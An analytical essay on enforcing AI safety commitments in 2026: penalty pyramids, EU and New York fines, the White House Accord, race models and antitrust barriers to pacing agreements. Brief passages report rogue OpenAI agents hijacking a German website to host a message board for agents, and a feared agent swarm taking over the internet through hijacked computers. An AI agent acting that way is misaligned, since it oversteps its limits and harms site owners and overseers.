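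In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe enforcement as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most cases should end, the regulator persuades. If that fails, it sends a warning, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. Persuasion works better when the firm knows what can follow. A regulator whose only penalty is closing the firm will struggle to make a credible threat over a minor breach, because the firm knows the public would not accept such a measure.

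The American government has mild and severe ways to enforce its demands on frontier AI developers, but few in between. CAISI can ask a developer to fix a fault, and other officials can block a model's export or exclude its maker from defence contracts. No federal agency can impose a moderate fine on a developer for poor safety testing. Officials therefore have to choose between making a request and taking a measure so severe that it may end up in court.

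A flexible agency can also become too friendly with the firms it oversees. To prevent this, Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving public-interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat in the negotiations. This would be difficult in AI, where much of the information is secret for good reason.

### Evidence from other industries

Workplace safety provides some of the best evidence on penalties. In *Does Regulatory Enforcement Work?*, Gray and Scholz (1993) studied thousands of American factories and found that injuries fell by 22 percent in the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty. In *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, Gray and Mendeloff (2005) used newer data and found that this effect shrank from 19 percent in 1979–85 to 11 percent in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1 percent in 1992–98. They could not fully explain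 the decline. Inspections without penalties did not reduce injuries in any of these periods.

*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) found that Californian workplaces chosen at random for inspection had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than similar workplaces that inspectors could have chosen but did not. The random choice matters because inspectors often visit a factory after something has gone wrong, when its injury rate might have fallen anyway.

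Without penalties, an industry agreement may not change how its members behave. After a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American chemical industry's trade association required its members to join a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox found no evidence that members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical firms, and some evidence that they did so more slowly. At the time, the programme had no outside audits and did not expel members for poor performance.

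Companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises when a regulator is watching. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined American industrial sites that had committed to policing their own compliance with air pollution law. Sites under heavy surveillance were more likely to keep the commitment. Sites were less likely to keep it if they had a poor compliance record or had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions. The finding about threats supports Ayres and Braithwaite's view that a regulator should keep its sanctions in the background.

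There is less evidence that regulators move up and down the pyramid. For *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) surveyed businesses that Australia's competition and consumer regulator had investigated. They found little sign that the regulator matched its severity to each firm's behaviour, and only modest evidence that firms complied better when it did.

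These studies measure injuries and emissions, which happen often enough to count. A frontier developer might skip a safety test ten times without an accident and then cause a very large one, so a regulator would have to penalise skipped tests before any harm occurs.

### What a fine is worth to a large developer

The European Union can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act's timetable gave the European Commission this power from August 2026. The 3 percent figure sets the maximum for any provider with a turnover above €500 million.

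For a firm with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is €1.2 billion. If the firm thinks there is a 25 percent chance that the Commission will catch it and impose the full amount, the expected fine is €300 million, less than three days' turnover. A firm that cares only about money would break the rule whenever it expected to gain more than that. If it stood to gain €1 billion from an early release, only a chance of the maximum fine above 83 percent would deter it. Even a certain fine would not deter it from a breach worth more than €1.2 billion.

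The maximum fine is based on turnover in the preceding financial year, which favours fast-growing firms. A maximum fine imposed on Anthropic in 2026 would have been about $138 million, or 0.4 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of that year.

The fine is the only cost included in this calculation. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. If a quarter of the firm's €40 billion in sales came from Europe, a year's exclusion would reduce its sales by €10 billion. Customers may also leave a supplier that has broken a safety law. But the Commission would hesitate to withdraw a model that European hospitals and ministries rely on, the same credibility problem that Ayres and Braithwaite describe.

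New York's RAISE Act relies more on publicity than on fines. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its third-quarter revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $3 million in less than half an hour. A lawsuit over a false safety statement could do a developer much more harm, especially once it has shareholders who can also sue.

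### The record of voluntary promises

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made safety commitments to the Biden White House. The commitments were not binding and covered only future models more powerful than those already available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. The companies promised to test models internally and externally before release, protect them against theft and insider threats, label AI-generated content and share information about risks, according to Akin's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies*. Eight more companies joined that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) describes the promises as a first step while the administration worked on regulation.

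Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) later scored the companies on what they had disclosed publicly, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and the average for 16 companies was 53 percent. On protecting model files from theft, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies got zero. The low security scores may partly reflect sensible secrecy about defences. But the government has little reason to trust a promise that outsiders can't check, and a company gets little credit for keeping one.

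Anthropic made a stricter promise on its own in 2023, when it committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that pledge in a new version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

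Anthropic had a serious reason for the change. If a careful developer stops while less careful ones continue, the public may end up no safer, and the developer loses its influence over how others build AI. The old pledge committed Anthropic to accept S whatever its rivals did. A promise that depends on what others do is easier to keep and closer to the strategy Scholz recommended. However, the new promise does not apply when a rival is close behind, which is when a developer is under most pressure to cut corners. The episode also shows how weak a promise is when the firm that made it can rewrite it. Governments had no part in the pledge and no right to object to the change.

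The new policy, which dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause, took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. Anthropic then refused to give up its two limits on military use and lost its defence business as a result. Both commitments were voluntary, so Anthropic's different choices came down to what it expected to achieve by keeping each one. Refusing the Pentagon kept its own models out of uses it opposed, whereas pausing alone would not have stopped other developers.

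President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. All of these companies except xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft had made those commitments too, but did not sign the accord.

According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control:

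1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and should keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
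4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The Accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports that the signatories accept only that it "may make sense" to put the steps into law over time. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes the bargain as inviting the signatories to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

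The Accord is particularly weak on the choice of auditor. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Desai (2026) adds in *Schellman CEO* that it does not define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a demanding auditor, another could hire the firm that designed its controls, and both could claim to have kept the promise. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the Accord's text supports her objection. The audit reports also go to the company's own board, so a regulator might never see a bad one.

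The administration has since added dates. Officials met representatives of the six signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX attending for xAI. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to announce by then how they will implement their internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

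These deadlines improve the Accord because anyone can now see whether a company has missed one. They also set the auditor's appointment a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor is meant to check. Appointing auditors first could be useful if they help make the standards strict, but they would then be judging their own work.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, since private plaintiffs are already suing AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. Companies may therefore hesitate to adopt safety measures together, even when the White House has asked for them.

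A voluntary promise can still have some legal force. The FTC has long brought cases against companies that break their published privacy promises, arguing that this deceives consumers. It could try the same argument against a developer that advertised an audit it had never commissioned. According to Baker Botts, the FTC's current investigation of AI companies covers potentially deceptive practices. But the agency would have to show that a statement was misleading, and a firm can avoid the risk of a case by promising less.

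| Promise or rule | Who checks it | Penalty for a breach | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | No designated body | None | Average score of 53 percent in 2025 |
| Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 | Anthropic | None | Withdrawn in February 2026 |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Auditor chosen by the firm | None | First deadline on 31 December |
| RAISE Act | New York State | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
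| EU AI Act | European Commission | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | In force |

### Why a firm may ask for binding rules

On 9 September 2026, three weeks before the Accord, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory rules. It argued that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI also wants governments to agree on safety thresholds at which development should slow or stop.

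A penalty can make a promise easier to keep. In the example with T = 5 and R = 3, an expected penalty of 2.5 lowers the payoff from cheating to 2.5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. The firm then does better by keeping its promise even in a single round, and it no longer has to count on the other side's patience. A developer that already intends to test carefully loses little from a law that imposes such a penalty, and it can worry less that a less careful rival will release first.

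A firm about to sell shares also has reason to want settled rules. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for stock market listings at the time, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Investors can price a known compliance cost more easily than a law that might pass. Complying with the rules might also help a developer defend itself in court after an accident.

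OpenAI's request for US rules on powerful AI followed a gradual shift in its position, though NDTV's *OpenAI Seeks US Rules On Powerful AI Amid Anthropic Researcher's Warning* describes it as a reversal by a company that had resisted regulation. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* was already calling for legal frameworks that went beyond voluntary commitments. A month later, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), welcomed the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common baseline.

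Critics close to the White House argue that the companies want rules in order to protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors, according to NDTV. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for an anti-competitive "moat", Baker Botts reports. The suspicion is reasonable, because economists have often found that established firms benefit from rules their rivals can't afford to meet. But OpenAI asked that the rules apply only to the few companies building the most powerful models, and that they exempt open models. Its smaller rivals would then be exempt too, at least until they built models that powerful.

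Another doubt is that a company risks little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass. OpenAI wanted a law before Congress adjourned in December, which left very little time for a legislature that had never passed a comprehensive AI statute. It also endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously lobbied against, which would ordinarily be stronger evidence because state bills do become law. But Newsom signed two of the four the same day, according to The Business Times, so the public endorsement is very unlikely to have decided whether those two became law.

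OpenAI's conduct supports the case for a law better than its statement does. The Business Times also reports that rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a message board for other agents. Company officials had known about the hijacking for weeks without making it public. Lawmakers therefore have reason not to rely on the company's goodwill.

The treatment of state laws is a better test of what OpenAI wants. OpenAI's *Public policy agenda* supports overriding state laws on the same frontier risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised version that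 would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A developer should still support the revised bill if it mainly wants every rival to meet a minimum standard, but it has much less reason to if it mainly wants relief from state laws.

### When the government changes its mind

Firms also have reason to doubt the government's promises. Biden's administration followed the 2023 commitments with an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House boasts that Trump eliminated Biden's AI policies as soon as he returned to office. Trump's policy then moved from removing rules in 2025 to a testing order in June 2026 and the Accord in September.

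A government can go back on terms it accepted even when the president hasn't changed. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits in a two-year agreement in July 2025, but six months later Hegseth ordered officials to put terms that conflicted with those limits into every AI contract.

Political turnover lowers δ. Suppose each presidential term is one round, and the firm values the next term at 0.95 of this one but sees only a 50 percent chance that the next administration will honour the deal. Its effective δ is then 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, just below the threshold of 0.5. The firm may take the benefits of the deal now and put off its more burdensome obligations, such as building a permanent testing team or sharing secrets it can't take back.

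The prospect of a stricter successor can have the opposite effect. Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. If breaking the Accord would now lead to a much harsher law, P might fall from 1 to −3, which lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. The companies' January deadlines fall just as the new Congress begins work, so lawmakers can assess their performance before deciding whether to replace self-policing with a statute. This pressure weakens if the companies expect a harsh law either way, because they then gain less by keeping the Accord.

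State laws have been unstable too. Trump's order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with "onerous" AI laws. Five months earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker version in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A developer that had waited to prepare for the original act would have avoided spending money on duties that never took effect.

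Governments can make their promises more durable by making them harder to reverse. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), Levy and Spiller compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They found that private companies invested when something restrained the government from changing the rules arbitrarily. Detailed operating licences provided that restraint in Britain and Jamaica, for example. For AI, a statute would be more durable than an executive order, because repealing it takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and usually the president's signature.

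A contract can also make the state pay if it later changes the law. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators persuaded healthy banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting treatment. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, and some of the banks collapsed. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government was liable for breaking its contracts. Congress could still change the law, but taxpayers had to bear part of the cost.

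The same protection could be dangerous in AI. If a government had promised in 2023 to compensate developers for any new safety rule, it would now owe them money for rules addressing risks that few people understood then. A better contract would guarantee procedural protections, such as notice, published reasons and time to comply, but leave the government free to tighten the safety standard.

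## Competition among firms and among states

Most of the deals described so far involve one firm and one government, but both have rivals, which change what each can demand. A government with several suppliers can replace one that refuses its terms, as the Pentagon did when it moved from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. How much a safeguard harms a firm depends on whether its competitors adopt it too. A safety test that delays each of the firm's new models by a month does little harm if competitors also wait, but otherwise they have a month to win over its customers. A state that fears a foreign rival may also ask less of its own firms. President Trump, for example, gave the American lead over China as his reason for postponing the 2026 testing order.

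### What helps AI companies cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), argues that competition could push AI companies to invest less in safety than they would like. A company that cuts its safety work can move faster, which gives the others a reason to cut theirs. If they all do so, each keeps roughly the same competitive position but has a riskier product.

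The paper models this as a game between two companies. A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of safety work and defects if it does not. Either way, it still competes to build the better model. Let a be its payoff if both cooperate, b if it cooperates alone, c if it defects alone and d if both defect. Let p be the probability it gives to the other company cooperating. It should cooperate if

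p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this condition. The last column applies them to a firm and a government.

| Factor | Meaning for two companies | Does it apply to a firm and a government? |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Higher p: more confidence that the other will cooperate | Yes, but the firm also has to guess what the next administration will do |
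| Shared upside | Higher a: more to gain if both cooperate | Yes; both gain from secure software, for example |
| Low exposure | Higher b: less to lose from cooperating alone | Partly; a government can turn what a firm discloses into a legal order |
| Low advantage | Lower c: less to gain from exploiting the other's cooperation | In a different form; a government gains control or votes, not customers |
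| Shared downside | Lower d: more to lose if both defect | Partly; officials may have left office before an accident happens |

Trust alone may not be enough for companies to cooperate. Suppose a company's payoff is 3 if both companies cooperate, 0 if only it cooperates, 5 if only it defects, and 1 if both defect. It then does better by defecting even if it is certain that the other will cooperate. Now suppose customers leave a company that is visibly less careful than its rival, so that the payoff from defecting alone falls to 2.5. The company will cooperate if it thinks the other is more than 67 percent likely to do so. If long contracts also protect a careful company from losing customers to a careless one, the payoff from cooperating alone might rise to 0.5, which would lower that threshold to 50 percent.

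Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because a small shortcut may then be enough to put one of them ahead. A firm and a government seldom race each other, so this problem has no direct counterpart between them. Instead, the government is tempted to collect the firm's secrets and use them against it, and the firm is tempted to accept quick approval and neglect the tests it promised.

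A government can also change the payoffs by law, which neither company can do. Drug companies want to reach the market first too, but they generally do not race to the bottom on safety. The paper's most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make them bear more of the cost of failures. But when the government is a party to the deal, this power makes the relationship unequal, because a firm cannot fine a government that breaks the agreement.

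The paper offers a theory but does not test it. It assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, that companies choose deliberately whether to cooperate, and that each understands what the other is doing. It also treats companies as if they cared only about profit, which it describes as implausible but uses as a worst case. The assumption that companies understand each other's actions is especially doubtful for frontier AI, since OpenAI took weeks to learn what its own model had done to an Australian government website.

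### RAND's model of a race between states

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries, such as the United States and China. Both choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. In the model, exactly one of them will develop AGI.

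The first country to develop transformative AI receives A. The other receives a smaller payoff, B, which is still positive because that country can adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger of misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

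Suppose A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3. A country can then expect these payoffs:

| Its own choice | Rival keeps the baseline pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline pace | 70 | 58 − c |
| Accelerated pace | 82 − c | 70 − c |

If the rival accelerates, the country gains 12 by accelerating too, since it loses c either way. If the rival holds back, the country still gains 12 by accelerating, but it also loses c. The general formula for the gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B).

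When the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 10, both countries accelerate and get 60 each, although both would get 70 if neither did. When c is larger than the gain, mutual restraint becomes stable. With c = 20, a country that accelerated alone would get 62 instead of 70. But mutual acceleration is also stable, so each country needs some confidence that the other will hold back. If Askell and colleagues' p represents that confidence, restraint is the better choice only when p is above (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c, which here is 12/20, or 60 percent.

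In another version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Let n be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. Until it does, a country earns C per round if both hold back, D if both accelerate and F if it accelerates alone. If both respond to a single breach by accelerating for good, restraint is stable when

c + (C − D) × n/(1 − n) > (1 − n)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + n(F − D).

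Suppose c = 10, which was too low to prevent a race in the one-round game, with C = 3, D = 2 and F = 5. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the left side is 19 and the right side is 3.9, so both countries hold back. At 90 percent, the two sides are 10.1 and 11.1, so both countries accelerate. Governments that think AGI is imminent therefore have less reason to wait. The threat of retaliation works only if each country can detect a breach, so Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification.

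They acknowledge that the model leaves out a great deal. The table shows how some of its assumptions affect the result.

| Assumption | What changes if it is false |
|---|---|
| Being first is worth more than being second | If a follower can copy cheaply and B exceeds A, there is little reason to race |
| Accelerating improves the chance of being first | An early accident could cause a backlash that stalls the faster country |
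| One country's acceleration brings the full cost c | If a second one adds to the danger, holding back can pay even against a racing rival |
| Both countries have the same payoffs | The country that expects more from winning may race while the other wants a deal |
| Both judge the risks alike | One may think restraint is stable while the other sees a prisoner's dilemma |
| Only two countries take part | Other states would have to hold back as well |
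| Governments decide how fast their firms go | Firms may accelerate even when their government has promised restraint |

The last assumption matters most for relations between firms and governments. A state that cannot monitor its own AI firms or slow them down has little to offer a foreign rival in a deal on the pace of AI development. It would need working arrangements with its firms before it could make other states a credible promise.

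### How rivalry with China changes American demands

RAND's model also suggests that domestic safeguards are more likely to survive foreign competition if they barely slow a country down, because x then stays close to one half. If x is 0.45 instead of 0.3, the gain from accelerating falls from 12 to 3, and restraint becomes stable even with c = 10. A short safety test with a fixed deadline is therefore easier to keep than an open-ended review, even if the review would find more problems.

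Fear of China has not stopped the US government from restricting particular models, though it gave up the idea of a compulsory review. Fortune (2026) reported that US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for several weeks and that OpenAI had to split GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers. Rivalry seems to have weakened rules that would slow every developer, but not the government's willingness to limit who can use a powerful model. AI firms may find this harder to plan for than a uniform test, because they face few routine duties but may suddenly lose a product.

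A developer that dislikes a safety rule can also warn that the rule will help China, and officials who cannot check the claim may give way. However, the developer's country would lose its lead only if the rule delayed development by longer than the lead. A firm that makes this argument should therefore be able to say how long the delay would be.

### The 2026 calls to slow development

At the end of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no company or country can slow down alone. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but it did not ask for a pause.

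The signatures did not commit any company to anything, but they may still have helped. Askell and colleagues note that cooperation can depend on each side knowing that the others share its concern, and the statement gave each company evidence that staff at the others did. It could not solve the problem described in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), that a lab that slows down alone would fall behind its competitors.

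Anthropic's chief executive went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He considered current models far more informative, and believed an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

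Anthropic promised to host outside evaluators, and Amodei also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the limits could be checkpoints. For example, if a model could break into software on its own at a certain success rate, it would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer continued development. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, or the use of AI systems to improve other AI systems.

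Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Musk wrote only "Dario is right" and named no policy, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Three days after the essay, OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

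The replies fit the five factors fairly well. Hosting evaluators barely slows a company down and gives its rivals more reason to trust it, so Anthropic and OpenAI could both promise it without waiting for the others. A company that limited its training would lose ground to a competitor that ignored the limit, and neither Altman's reply nor Musk's included one. Lawfare quotes a leading developer's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such an offer removes the risk of stopping alone, but it has no effect until somebody can verify what the others are doing.

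Anthropic also stood to gain from a collective slowdown. Karpf notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his essay. A limit that applied to everyone could preserve its lead. This is a reason to check who would set the limit and how, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

The US government refused to slow AI development. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, and the White House Accord later that month left the pace of development to the companies. Chinese state media had a different objection. Amodei had argued that pacing could preserve the American lead, and China Daily objected that a safety framework without China "is not quite global". In RAND's terms, mutual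 restraint depends partly on a shared view of the risks, which the two countries lacked.

### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

American antitrust law may punish companies for agreeing to slow AI development. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing and plain limits on output, without examining their effects, and judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

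A pact to slow the improvement of AI models could count as a limit on output. If a court saw it that way, the law firm thinks that safety justifications probably wouldn't save it. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where the engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because bidding would lead to shoddy and dangerous work.

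Companies are safer if they jointly research how to test models while each sets its own development schedule. This arrangement would allow much of what Askell and colleagues recommend, since they want companies to cooperate on safety and keep competing on technology. It would not allow the agreed limits on training in Amodei's proposal.

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) on 18 September, six days after the essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and triple damages. They argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, and Stan reports that they cite no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They also treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence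 that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption as evidence of intent.

The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. The case is weakest on whether the companies made an agreement at all, since a supportive post on social media does not commit a company to a slower schedule. But even a weak case can discourage cooperation if a company's lawyers advise it to stop talking to competitors until a court has ruled.

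### How a government could lift the limits

The quickest remedy would be guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC. As Lawfare suggests, they could state that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. Anthropic has asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law permits, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). But guidance would not stop private plaintiffs like those in the *Buist* case from suing.

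Congress could provide stronger antitrust protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection, but Holland & Knight considers it only partial for pacing agreements. A new statute could protect discussions of specified topics, such as dangerous abilities and the tests for them, but not discussions of prices, customers or release dates. Amodei asked for something similar, a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

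A government could also set the limit itself. A law would spare companies from having to reach an agreement with their competitors, and it would bind those that refuse to cooperate. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei considers regulation of every American frontier developer the most effective method. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that the *Buist* plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for rules. But the government must be willing to slow its own industry, and it has less reason to do so if it fears losing to China.

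### Whether a few large firms make this easier

Small groups can reach and monitor agreements more easily than large ones. Suppose a company will hold back only if all its rivals do, and it thinks each rival is 90 percent likely to. If the rivals choose independently, the chance that all of them hold back is 73 percent with three rivals but only 35 percent with ten. A government also needs fewer evaluators to watch four companies than to watch eleven.

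The number of companies may matter less than how far ahead the leader is. Askell and colleagues leave open how the number of developers affects cooperation, but they cite research suggesting that a leader far ahead of its rivals has less incentive to trade safety for speed. Two evenly matched companies might therefore take more risks than five with a clear leader.

Critics fear that the companies will use the same advantages to protect themselves. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The American Conservative expects a cartel that shuts out newcomers. It also doubts the evaluators' independence, and reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with a contract that large would have a strong financial reason to please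 its client.

A group of firms small enough to police a safety agreement is also small enough to police a secret agreement on prices. The terms of an agreement are therefore a better guide to whether it is collusive than the number of members. An agreement is less suspicious if it publishes its safety thresholds, lets any company that meets them release its model, and leaves members to compete on price and for customers. It is more suspicious if members privately exchange launch dates or can decide who may join.

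A government could reduce the danger of collusion by attending the meetings, publishing the terms and keeping the power to end the agreement. Amodei said officials would need only to permit the talks, not take part in them, but permission without supervision would give the public little protection against a cartel. Until a government permits the talks, companies that want to agree on a slower pace must either accept the antitrust risk or continue to race.

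## Dividing the work of governance

A government that lets competing developers agree on safety limits still has to decide who writes the limits, who checks that companies follow them and who punishes companies that don't. *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (Leung, 2019), the transcript of a 2018 talk, divides this work into setting rules, creating shared knowledge and measurements, putting commitments into practice, and enforcement. It helps to separate enforcement into checking and punishment, because checking requires technical skill and punishment requires legal power.

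| Task | Who is best placed | Why | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | States, with technical drafts from firms | Only a state can bind a firm that objects | Statutes go out of date |
| Producing knowledge | Firms, with government testers | Firms have the logs; states have secret intelligence | Firms choose what to disclose |
| Carrying out safeguards | Firms | Only the developer can retrain its model or watch it in use | Safeguards cost time and money |
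| Checking compliance | Independent auditors or state inspectors | They gain nothing from an early launch | A paid auditor may fear losing its client |
| Punishing breaches | States | Courts can enforce fines and orders | Officials may abuse severe penalties |

Most of the disagreement is over who should set rules and who should check compliance. Firms know which rules would work, but they lack the authority to impose them on each other. Outsiders who check compliance have less reason than the developer to overlook a fault, but they depend on the developer for access. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts placed most of the responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, but judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable.

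### The case for letting firms lead

Leung argued that states were badly equipped to lead in the early years of AI governance, though she accepted the usual reasons for expecting them to: they have political authority, only they can pass laws, and they have a duty to provide public goods that nobody else will pay for. Their laws assume that technology doesn't change, and their powers end at the border. Few officials understand AI well enough to judge an uncertain risk, so a government tends either to clamp down early out of fear or to do too little too late.

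Private AI laboratories learn about new abilities as they appear, which lets them update a rule before it goes out of date. They also hire and sell across borders, so one company's policy can take effect in many countries at once.

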